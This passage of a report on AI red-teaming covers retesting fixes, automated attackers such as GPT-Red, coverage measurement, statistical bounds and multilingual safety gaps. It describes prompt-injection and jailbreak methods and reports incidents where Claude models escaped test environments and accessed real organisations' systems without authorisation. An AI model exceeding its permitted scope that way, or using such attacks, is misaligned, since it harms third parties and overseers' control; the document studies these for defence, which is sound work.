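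After a fix, a developer can replay the attacks that worked before or invite people to look for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from the outside biology and cybersecurity campaigns. This is a useful check that the fixes worked, but it doesn't show how long the same experts would have needed to get around them.

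External testers do not always get to retest a system before release. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards. By the launch day of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had patched the institute's seven attacks, but in the system card published that day it described further testing of the updated system as still to come.

### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

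Campaigns with human experts are slow to repeat, so developers try to build automated tests from their results. For the voice problem, OpenAI collected clips that included other preset voices, human speakers and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. It then measured the classifier's recall (the share of wrong voices it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Recall was 100% in English and in other languages. Precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 would cut off a conversation by mistake.

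The perfect recall applies only to OpenAI's own collection of clips, so a voice or recording condition missing from it could still cause problems. The test is nonetheless an improvement on what existed before. Most of OpenAI's automated tests of GPT-4o scored only the text of its answers, and a transcript doesn't show whose voice was used, so OpenAI could not know to test for the imitation until somebody heard it.

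OpenAI also reuses testers' prompts directly. It ran the difficult biology prompts from the ChatGPT agent campaign on the model without the outer layers of protection, and the model responded safely to 87.9% of them. A month later, GPT-5's reasoning version responded safely to 92.1% of the same prompts. As with the ART benchmark, a better score against old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

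When a campaign yields too few examples for a test, a model can produce more. For DALL-E 3, staff used testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write variations on them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. This method produces many more test prompts, but they are all based on failures that a few people happened to find. The jailbreak test in the GPT-5.5 card also came out of red-teaming exercises, but it uses an attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation.

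### Automated attackers

Testers automate some of the search for weaknesses. Microsoft's red team, for example, had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 and then used a software toolkit to run almost a million adversarial conversations. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (late 2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that the company used to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

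GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort of the same kind. It is a language model that writes an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it together with a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

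To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the prompt-injection contest of Dziemian and colleagues and ran it against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports success in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human testers. These figures count scenarios broken, not attempts, and a program can try far more variations than a person. The comparison also comes from the company that built GPT-Red. In a more practical test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

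GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports higher success rates for a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, with more than 90% working on GPT-5 and just under 23% on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the results don't show how well the model would resist a person with a different style of attack.

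Human testers still have plenty to do. According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images and at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers handle easily. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for all the variations. People also have to decide what a scenario should contain and what counts as harm. GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection, where success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent sent a private file. It is much harder to score whether a long answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon.

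One of GPT-Red's best-known discoveries is an attack that plants false notes in another model's reasoning. A group of outside researchers came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in an OpenAI hackathon, though OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. Since people without OpenAI's computing budget also found the attack, keeping GPT-Red inside the company won't stop outsiders from finding some of its attacks.

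### What campaigns cost the people involved

Human campaigns are expensive. Over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or roughly 12 hours each. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, their time alone would cost half a million dollars. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run such campaigns at scale.

A tester who checks whether a model will produce racist abuse has to think up ways to elicit it and then read the results, which may be about their own group. Ahmad and colleagues say such work can cause psychological harm and is especially concerning for members of marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Automated attackers may reduce testers' exposure, but someone still has to read enough of the output to know whether the automated judge is right.

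A successful campaign also produces records of working attacks, sometimes including the model's dangerous answers. If these records leaked, they could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Developers therefore restrict access to them, and OpenAI left the details of the prompt-injection attacks out of the ChatGPT agent system card for this reason. The precaution is sensible, but it means outside readers cannot check whether OpenAI judged the findings correctly.

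Early access can give testers an advantage. A researcher who sees a model before release gets a head start on papers about it, and a security firm can prepare a product before its competitors know what the model does. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say it needs addressing, but they don't propose a specific remedy. Secrecy agreements limit what testers can reveal, but testers keep the knowledge they gained.

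### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 outside testing also harmed people who had no part in it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment.

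The test environment was misconfigured, and the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards. Testers remove these safeguards to measure what a model can do, but containment then depends entirely on the test environment. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 past evaluation runs, which suggests that nobody had recognised them at the time.

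UK AISI reported a separate case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so preventing these actions depended on the model staying within its permission even though it was technically able to go further, rather than on a better-sealed environment.

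Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones, Reuters reported. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that outside testing had resumed. The pause was hard to avoid, but while it lasted, outsiders could not check the unreleased models for dangerous cyber abilities. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for third-party testers and changes to containment and monitoring. It also quotes Anthropic blaming both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

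In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since built tests from the incidents. One is a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope, so a model can pass only by staying within that scope and failing to get the flag.

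## What coverage means and how it can be measured

People who ask about a red-teaming campaign's coverage usually want to know whether the testers looked in enough places. The list of findings and the counts that a developer receives don't show this. Coverage can refer to who was on the team, what the team tested, or how deeply it tested, and a campaign can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

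Suppose a developer recruits a Nigerian banker who speaks Yoruba. The red team now has expertise in both Yoruba and finance. If she spends her week checking, in English, whether the model reproduces song lyrics, nobody has tested financial fraud in Yoruba. If she asks once for a scam letter in Yoruba and the model refuses, that risk has been tested, but too little to learn much.

The headcounts for GPT-4o describe only the team. OpenAI reported that its testers spoke 45 languages, but this figure doesn't show which languages they used in testing. The system card lists what they tested, including fraud, copyright, bias and private information. It lists "multilingual observations" as a separate item, so a reader can't tell which languages the testers used for each of the other risks.

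### A grid of cells

The possible tests form a grid in which each cell is one combination of risk area, language, place, type of attack and model version. Coverage is the share of relevant cells that testers have tested to a stated depth. In a grid with only two axes, risk area and language, financial fraud in Yoruba is one cell. A finer grid would split that cell into many. One of them might be loan scams aimed at people in Lagos, requested through role-play and tested on the final release candidate.

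The definition includes "relevant" because some combinations are harmless or make no sense. A developer should still be able to explain why it left them out. The definition includes "to a stated depth" because otherwise a single attempt would count as covering a cell.

The figures in OpenAI's card are enough to build a rough grid of this kind, though the card doesn't include one. A footnote lists 26 fields in which testers reported expertise, including chemistry, finance and child safety. Pairing each field with each of the 45 languages gives 1,170 cells.

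If 100 testers each had two languages and two fields, each could work in four cells, and together they could reach at most 400, or about 34% of the grid. Two languages and two fields are assumptions, because the card doesn't give numbers per person. The real maximum is lower because testers overlap. If everyone's two languages included English, half of each person's cells would be in the English row, which has only 26 cells. The team could then reach at most those 26 plus 200 in other languages, or 19% of the grid.

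Early versions of the model had far fewer testers. The ten people in the first phase could cover at most 40 cells, about 3%. The four phases had 170 places in total, so either some people took part in more than one phase or "more than 100" was a conservative figure. If there were 170 different testers, they could cover up to 680 cells, or 58%, if none of their cells overlapped.

All of these percentages describe the team. The 26 fields are subjects the testers knew rather than risks they tested, so a filled cell means only that OpenAI had somebody suitable. OpenAI also had no reason to fill all 1,170 cells, since child safety matters in every language but anthropology is probably a low priority in most of them. But the exercise shows how little can be learned about the combinations from a list of languages and a list of fields. The same two lists would be accurate if the team had somebody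 for only 45 of the 1,170 cells, one for each language.

### Depth

Suppose testers try a cell *n* times and the model never fails. If every try has the same chance *p* of producing a failure, and the tries are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

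*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Zero failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174.

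| Clean tries | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 43% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,700 | 0.11% | 0.11% |

If a campaign makes 3,000 tries in 45 languages and 90% are in English, English gets 2,700 tries and each of the other 44 languages gets about seven. If the model never fails, its failure rate in English is probably no higher than about 0.1%. In any one of the other languages, about seven tries without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35%.

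Adding the small samples together can still hide a high failure rate in one language. The 300 tries outside English put an upper bound of about 1% on the average failure rate across the 44 languages. But the model could give dangerous answers to 35% of harmful requests in one language and to none in the others, and the average would still be only 0.8%. A developer could then accurately report that failures outside English are rare.

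The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. Testers reuse templates and paraphrase each other, so if the model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 2,700 English tries carry about as much information as 800 independent ones. This correction is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends calculating the actual bound with a statistical model of the dependence.

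Adaptive attacks are an even bigger problem. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If the seven tries in Yoruba were steps in one person's attack, then *n* is 1 and the bound is 95%. That bound also applies to the share of such attacks that would succeed rather than the share of prompts. A developer that reports depth therefore has to say what it counted as a try.

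### Where the cells come from

Developers usually start from a risk taxonomy, a list that sorts possible harms into categories. Ahmad and colleagues' list of test areas, for example, includes privacy, elections and tool use.

A grid built on a taxonomy is easy to read and shows which categories nobody tested, but it can't show categories that nobody thought to include. For example, a grid designed for a text chatbot would have had no cell for GPT-4o occasionally answering in an imitation of the user's voice. Majumdar and colleagues think current red-teaming has a larger gap of this kind, because it concentrates on flaws in the model and overlooks what happens when the model interacts with other software, users and institutions. A bank could test every category of forbidden answer without checking whether its loan officers approve whatever the assistant recommends.

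A grid also has to record where testers looked, even if they found nothing. Some published coverage scores count only the areas where testers found something. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on an automated attacker, scores coverage by how many of six threat categories the attacker succeeded in, so one success in each category would give the maximum score.

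*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), also on automated attacks, comes closer to the grid described here because it combines content policies with languages. But its score still depends on finding failures, and *Jailbreak-Zero* acknowledges that a higher score could mean either a better attacker or a less safe model. The score may be fine for comparing attackers on the same model, but it is a misleading measure of a campaign, because a model that resisted every attack would have almost no coverage, however thorough the search.

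### STAR and the assignment of testers to cells

Testers who can choose what to attack tend to pick areas they know well or where attacks succeed easily. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google tried assigning testers to specific areas instead. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google chatbot, averaging about 16 turns per conversation.

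For each conversation, software filled in a template with a random combination of values to produce what the researchers call "parameterised instructions". These named a rule for the tester to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be (low, medium or high), and a use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Testers had to choose their own topic before they started.

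This spread the attacks fairly evenly across the targeted groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The study had members of each group judge the attacks on that group, and it couldn't recruit enough people from these three. Coverage therefore depends on whether suitable people are available, even when software can assign any cell.

The even spread also let the researchers find a failure that testing each category separately would have missed. Race and gender in combination made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither did alone. The chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. With open-ended instructions, the researchers might have had too few conversations about some combinations to notice this.

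Weidinger and colleagues also compared STAR with two earlier efforts in which testers had more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each, added a set that ordinary users had flagged as showing undesirable behaviour, and sorted everything by meaning into 20 clusters. Seven of the clusters show the pattern:

| Theme of the cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
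|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Racism | 645 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Medicine and wellness | 564 | 139 | 147 | 124 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 | 13 |
| Refusals and AI training | 35 | 128 | 682 | 347 |
| Advice and recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
| Software and image analysis | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |

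The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The counts support a weaker version of this claim. STAR's testers did focus on the topics they were assigned, mainly bias and medical topics. But the three largest clusters contain 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR's coverage was, if anything, slightly more concentrated. The comparison also used existing datasets on different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions. STAR provides stronger evidence that developers can direct testers to chosen topics than that structured instructions broaden coverage.

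All the testers lived in the United States and attacked in English, though the researchers say the method could be extended to other languages. The researchers used no more than five parameters because people can keep only so many instructions in mind. They warn that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as a starting point.

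The main obstacle is the number of cells, which is the product of the number of values on each axis. The sample has to grow with it to give reliable results in every cell. STAR has 15 demographic groups: four racial labels, three gender labels and eight combinations of the two. With two rules there are 30 cells, and with three levels of aggression there are 90, all in one language and on one model.

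STAR's testers spent about 12 minutes on each conversation, or 1,614 hours in total. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% in each of the 1,170 cells from the GPT-4o example would take 299 clean tries per cell, or about 350,000 in total. At STAR's pace, that would take roughly 67,500 hours, more than 13 times what outside testers and experts spent on GPT-5. Even a large developer has to choose which cells to test that thoroughly.

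### Weighting cells by users and severity

One way to set priorities is to give each cell a weight and report the share of the total weight that testers reached. Suppose that in a typical week, 900 people ask a model about fraud in English, 90 ask about it in Yoruba, and 10 ask in English for help with a biological weapon. A campaign that tests only the two fraud cells covers two-thirds of the cells and 99% of the people. If the developer weights each bioweapon request 1,000 times as heavily as a fraud request, the same campaign covers 9% of the total weight.

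Reporting both figures would show whether a high percentage came from testing easy or common cases. But there is no neutral way to choose the factor of 1,000, and a developer that sets the weights after the campaign can get almost any result, so it would be better to publish them beforehand.

User counts are more objective but can also mislead. Attackers don't have to behave like typical users, and they may choose a rarely used language because its safeguards are weaker. Weighting by user counts would then give the least weight to the cell they are most likely to attack. It also leaves out victims who don't use the model, such as people who receive a scam letter.

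Usage data can still reveal topics that red teams miss. In STAR's comparison, 30% of the conversations that users flagged concerned advice and recommendations, but only about 1% of STAR's did, and the Anthropic and DEF CON testers also mostly ignored the subject. Some of those users may just have been annoyed by poor answers, but a team focused on crime and hate speech will probably miss problems that people run into with advice.

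Kaur found a similar gap in two public sets of harmful prompts. The prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 queries from real users. Harmful prompts ought to differ from ordinary ones, so this doesn't prove the sets are badly designed. Comparing the prompts with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

### Diversity scores

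A thousand attempts in one cell may all be versions of the same trick. Diversity scores are meant to detect this by measuring how much the prompts differ. *Jailbreak-Zero* samples 1,000 successful prompts for each combination of policy and language and counts the distinct topics. Other scores convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate the average distance between these lists.

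These scores are easy to compute and useful for detecting when a campaign keeps repeating similar attacks, but they are less useful for showing that a campaign was thorough. A tester can use the same role-play to ask about 50 different crimes and get a high score for topics while testing only one way around the safeguards. Random, useless prompts also score well, so a diversity score needs a separate check that the attacks were serious. Weidinger and colleagues caution that their map of conversations may partly reflect differences in style between models, and between testers and real users.

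For this reason, some later work counts techniques as well as topics. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, argues that evaluations should report coverage of techniques alongside the attack success rate. It defines a technique as a way of constructing the text that an attacker inserts into material an agent reads. It notes that two of the seven strategies in PIMiner, an automated attacker, supply about 80% of the examples PIMiner works from. GPT-Red also converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

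Developers train the next model on successful attacks, so testing with a narrow range of attacks affects that model too. According to *AutoPI*, research on jailbreaks has found that training on a wider range of attack skills makes models more robust to unseen attacks, even with the same number of examples. Google DeepMind therefore rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different forms of manipulation rather than new wordings. Somebody still has to decide when two attacks are fundamentally different, and a list of known techniques, like a list of known harms, omits those not yet discovered.

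### New findings per hour

Developers can also look at how quickly testers are finding new problems. Suppose a team finds 20 new types of failure in its first 100 hours, eight in the next 100 and three in the 100 after that. Plotting the running total against time gives a discovery curve, and a curve that flattens suggests there is little left to find. The team could agree in advance to stop when the rate of discovery drops below some level. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) discusses such a rule for fuzzing, which tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs to see what breaks. In its example, testing stops when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

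A developer could publish such a curve without revealing any attack, and it would be more informative than a total. OpenAI's figure of 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, from a GPT-5 biology campaign, gives only an average rate. If most of the jailbreaks came in the first two days, the testers may have been running out of ideas. If the testers were still finding them steadily on the tenth day, many more probably remained.

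But a curve can flatten because the testers are tired or all learned the same methods, and it can rise again without warning. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program and used the early results to forecast its coverage. After ten minutes the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%. It reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already reached new code. Most of the other forecasts were accurate to within one percentage point.

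Human testers also build on their discoveries. One good idea can lead to many related attacks, as when CAISI combined two apparently useless flaws in ChatGPT agent with a hijacking attack. Ecologists use similar curves to count species, and *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) observes that extending them seems to give good estimates, though nobody has justified this theoretically.

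### Estimating the types that nobody has found

Ecologists have a more formal approach to this problem, which Böhme adapted for software testing. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the nets have missed. The best clue is the number of species caught only once or twice, since common species provide almost no information about the missing ones. In red-teaming, each finding corresponds to an insect and each type of failure to a species.

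A hypothetical campaign produces 200 findings, which staff sort into 40 types. Testers found 18 types exactly once, six exactly twice and the other 16 more often. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates that at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) types remain unseen, where *f*₁ is the number of types found once and *f*₂ the number found twice. Here that is 18²/(2 × 6) = 27. By this estimate, the model has at least 67 types of failure, and the campaign found at most about 60% of them.

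To derive the formula, suppose findings arrive at random and a given type turns up λ times in a campaign on average. The chance that it never turns up is e^(−λ), that it turns up exactly once is λe^(−λ), and exactly twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding up each of these chances over all types gives the expected number of types found never (*f*₀), once (*f*₁) and twice (*f*₂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that *f*₁² can't be larger than *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, so *f*₀ must be at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). The two are equal only if every type is equally easy to find. In practice some are much harder to find, so the estimate is a minimum.

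A related estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed from wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new type. It is the number of types found only once divided by the total number of findings, or 18/200 = 9% here. Although the campaign has probably missed at least 40% of the types, those types are rare, so 91% of further findings would be of types already found. A developer worried about everyday harm might be satisfied with the 91%, but for biological weapons a single rare type could be the one that matters.

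These estimates depend heavily on how staff sort the findings. If they decide that six of the 18 types found once are really three tricks, each worded two ways, *f*₁ falls to 12, *f*₂ rises to nine, and the estimate of unseen types drops from 27 to eight. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the same estimators to text from language models, warns that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of types seen once. With coarser grouping, its estimates were about 191 types on one benchmark and 550 on another.

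Red-teaming also breaks the assumptions behind the formula. Chao1 treats findings as independent draws and assumes that each type's chance of turning up stays constant. Skilled testers keep changing those chances by pursuing whatever worked last. They also share tips, as the GPT-5 biology testers did on Slack. In some campaigns the developer fixes problems between rounds, so a common type can disappear. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, whereas Böhme requires that the same input always count as the same species.

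Prize money makes this worse, and the direction of the error depends on the rules. A contest that pays for every success gives contestants a reason to repeat what works. If they repeated six of the 18 single finds once each, *f*₁ and *f*₂ would both become 12 and the estimate would fall from 27 to six. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a problem discourages repeats. If five of the six types found twice had been reported only once, *f*₁ would be 23, *f*₂ would be one, and the estimate would rise to 264, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

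In his 2018 study, Böhme tested the ecological methods on six programs and found that they worked reasonably well even though the fuzzer adapted. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its successes. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The 2021 study includes corrected estimators for fuzzers, but these may not work for human testers, who adapt in less regular ways. When people do the testing, Chao1 is best used as a warning, because a large estimate is a good reason to keep looking but a small one is weak evidence that the search is complete.

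A more basic limitation would remain even if testers behaved like random nets. Böhme points out that estimates apply only to what the search method can reach, just as a net can't catch insects smaller than its mesh. If everyone on a team attacks in English, the failure types they find once or twice give some information about the failures they missed in English, but none about failures that occur only in Yoruba.

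## Languages and countries

Recent studies suggest that failures that occur only outside English are common in some models and almost absent in others. Sometimes a model looks safe in a language only because it doesn't understand the question.

### Why a safeguard may hold only in English

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely by training it on examples. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts. The model then has to apply its English training to languages with much less text in its training data. Researchers call languages with little usable text "low-resource", however many people speak them. Yoruba, for example, is low-resource although it has around 42 million speakers. A model may process Yoruba well enough to answer a harmful request but not well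 enough to identify it as one it should refuse.

The filters around a model can also work less well in languages other than English. *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, a 2025 study of Singapore's languages, notes that red-teaming in these languages is needed partly because existing tools for detecting toxic text are mostly designed for English.

 A filter that scans replies for the English word "password", for instance, won't notice the Khmer one.

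Many people also mix languages. Someone in Lagos may start a sentence in Yoruba and finish it in English, and a safeguard trained on text in one language at a time may miss the meaning of the whole sentence. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yoo and colleagues in which mixed-language attacks succeeded nearly 47% more often than English ones across ten models.

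Other failures have little to do with the language of the prompt. During a 2024 red-teaming challenge in Singapore, a tester asked a model, in English, for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. The tester flagged the answer because the names, which are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay, matched local stereotypes about each group's vices. A reader who doesn't know Singapore would probably see nothing wrong with the dialogue. The example comes from the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that ran the challenge.

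### What "tested in Yoruba" can mean

Even tests in Yoruba may be translations of English ones, such as a request for a fake letter from the US tax office. A translated test is useful for checking whether the model refuses in Yoruba what it refuses in English, but it doesn't show how the model handles the frauds that people in Nigeria encounter. Someone who knows those frauds has to write tests for them, and may well write in English, as the tester who asked about the prisoners did.

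Translated attacks can also be weaker than those real users would write. At a second Singapore challenge in January 2026, testers found that formal Malay prompts translated directly from English were less effective at extracting secrets than colloquial Malay prompts, according to IMDA (2026). A model that resists translated prompts may therefore still be vulnerable to colloquial ones.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

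In October 2026, Anyanwu and colleagues published a study using 400 prompts specific to Nigeria. They wrote 228 in English and adapted the other 172 from existing test sets, replacing general references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials. There were 100 prompts each on hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. A native Yoruba linguist corrected a Google translation of all 400 into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages.

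The researchers sent each prompt to six models with the harmful intent stated openly. Two native speakers per language scored the answers, and a third person settled disagreements. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, 120 per model in each language.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
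| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

According to the abstract, attack success rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. This is true of Pidgin, where attack success was higher than in English for four of the six models, but not of Yoruba, where it was higher for only two. With 120 answers per model and language, a gap of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini's five-point rise in Pidgin is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but its 23-point rise in Yoruba is unlikely to be chance.

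Qwen3 32B has the lowest rate of harmful answers in the table, 1% in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%. A developer that counted only harmful answers would record this as the model's best result. Aya 101 understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts even though its training explicitly included the language, so a list of supported languages doesn't reliably show which languages a model understands.

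GPT-4o mini's results in Yoruba are more worrying, because the model understood most of the prompts but refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood even more of the prompts and still gave few harmful answers. This suggests that a model can be good at Yoruba without being less safe in it, though Anyanwu and colleagues can't tell which training choices made the difference.

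The comprehension scores also have problems. They imply that GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. The annotators may have seen no sign of understanding in some of its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but was scored as understanding only 8%, perhaps because it sometimes repeated the prompt word for word. Even so, reporting comprehension alongside harm is clearly better than reporting harm alone.

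### The findings of 2023 and newer models

Concern about low-resource languages goes back to two studies from 2023, which Anyanwu and colleagues summarise. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful English prompts into these languages reliably got past safety filters. Deng and colleagues found that models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

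Newer results are less uniform. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tests models working as agents in multi-turn conversations in seven languages. It compares languages by hazard ratio, which here means how likely an attack is to succeed at any given turn, relative to English. Gemini 3 Flash was more susceptible in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. French has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-Next was less susceptible in Hindi and Telugu than in English, but this seems to be mainly because it used its tools imperfectly in those languages and the output didn't achieve what the attacker wanted. This result is much like Qwen3 32B's good score in Yoruba, and it may disappear once Qwen3-Next gets better at Hindi.

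The 2023 studies don't show whether current models are still weaker outside English. The six models in the Nigerian study were already old when it appeared, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next are not the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer still has to measure the gap on the model it plans to release.

### Disinformation tests built from local fact-checks

Translation is especially unhelpful for disinformation, because false stories depend on local politicians and conflicts. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) started instead from 9,815 claims that fact-checkers in India and the United States examined between 2022 and 2024. The Indian claims were in English and Hindi, and the American ones in English and Spanish.

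Software grouped related claims into 501 narratives, such as claims blaming celebrity deaths on the COVID-19 vaccine. For each narrative, GPT-4o made a knowledge graph of the people, places and things involved and the links between them, then used it to write instructions for producing a misleading social media post. A researcher who knew the language and place removed instructions that made no sense or weren't misinformation. The team gave the rest to four models, and an automated judge scored each result from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a success.

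GPT-4o complied with 88% of the attacks in American English, American Spanish and Indian English, and with 94% or 95% in Hindi. GPT-4o mini complied with at least 95% in every group. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, complied least often, with rates from 18% in Spanish to 39% in Hindi. GPT-4o's rates may be inflated because it wrote the attacks, so they had already passed its safeguards once. However, the rates were fairly stable when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the attacks instead.

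The similar rates across languages are not very reassuring. Cuevas and colleagues suggest there may be no gap because the models had hardly any defences to begin with. But Llama 3.1 8B, the best-defended model, showed a clear weakness in Hindi when the team asked for a news headline instead of a post and changed the wording slightly.

The content of the attacks differed much more between the two countries than the success rates did. None of the five people named most often in the Indian narratives were among the top five in the American ones, while the lists for two languages within one country overlapped heavily. In the Indian tests, models mostly refused material about religious conflict and prominent politicians, whereas in the American tests they refused some attacks about foreign wars and public figures. Translating the American tests into Hindi would therefore still have produced tests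 about American politics.

The method depends on claims that someone has already fact-checked. Cuevas and colleagues say fact-checks are available for more than 70 countries, but they found only 646 suitable claims in American Spanish. All three languages they studied are relatively well represented in training data.

### Singapore's challenges of 2024 and 2026

The first Singapore challenge brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries in November 2024. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. The in-person group tested in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Testers looked for cultural bias and had to behave like ordinary users, so the exercise was less adversarial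 than most red-teaming.

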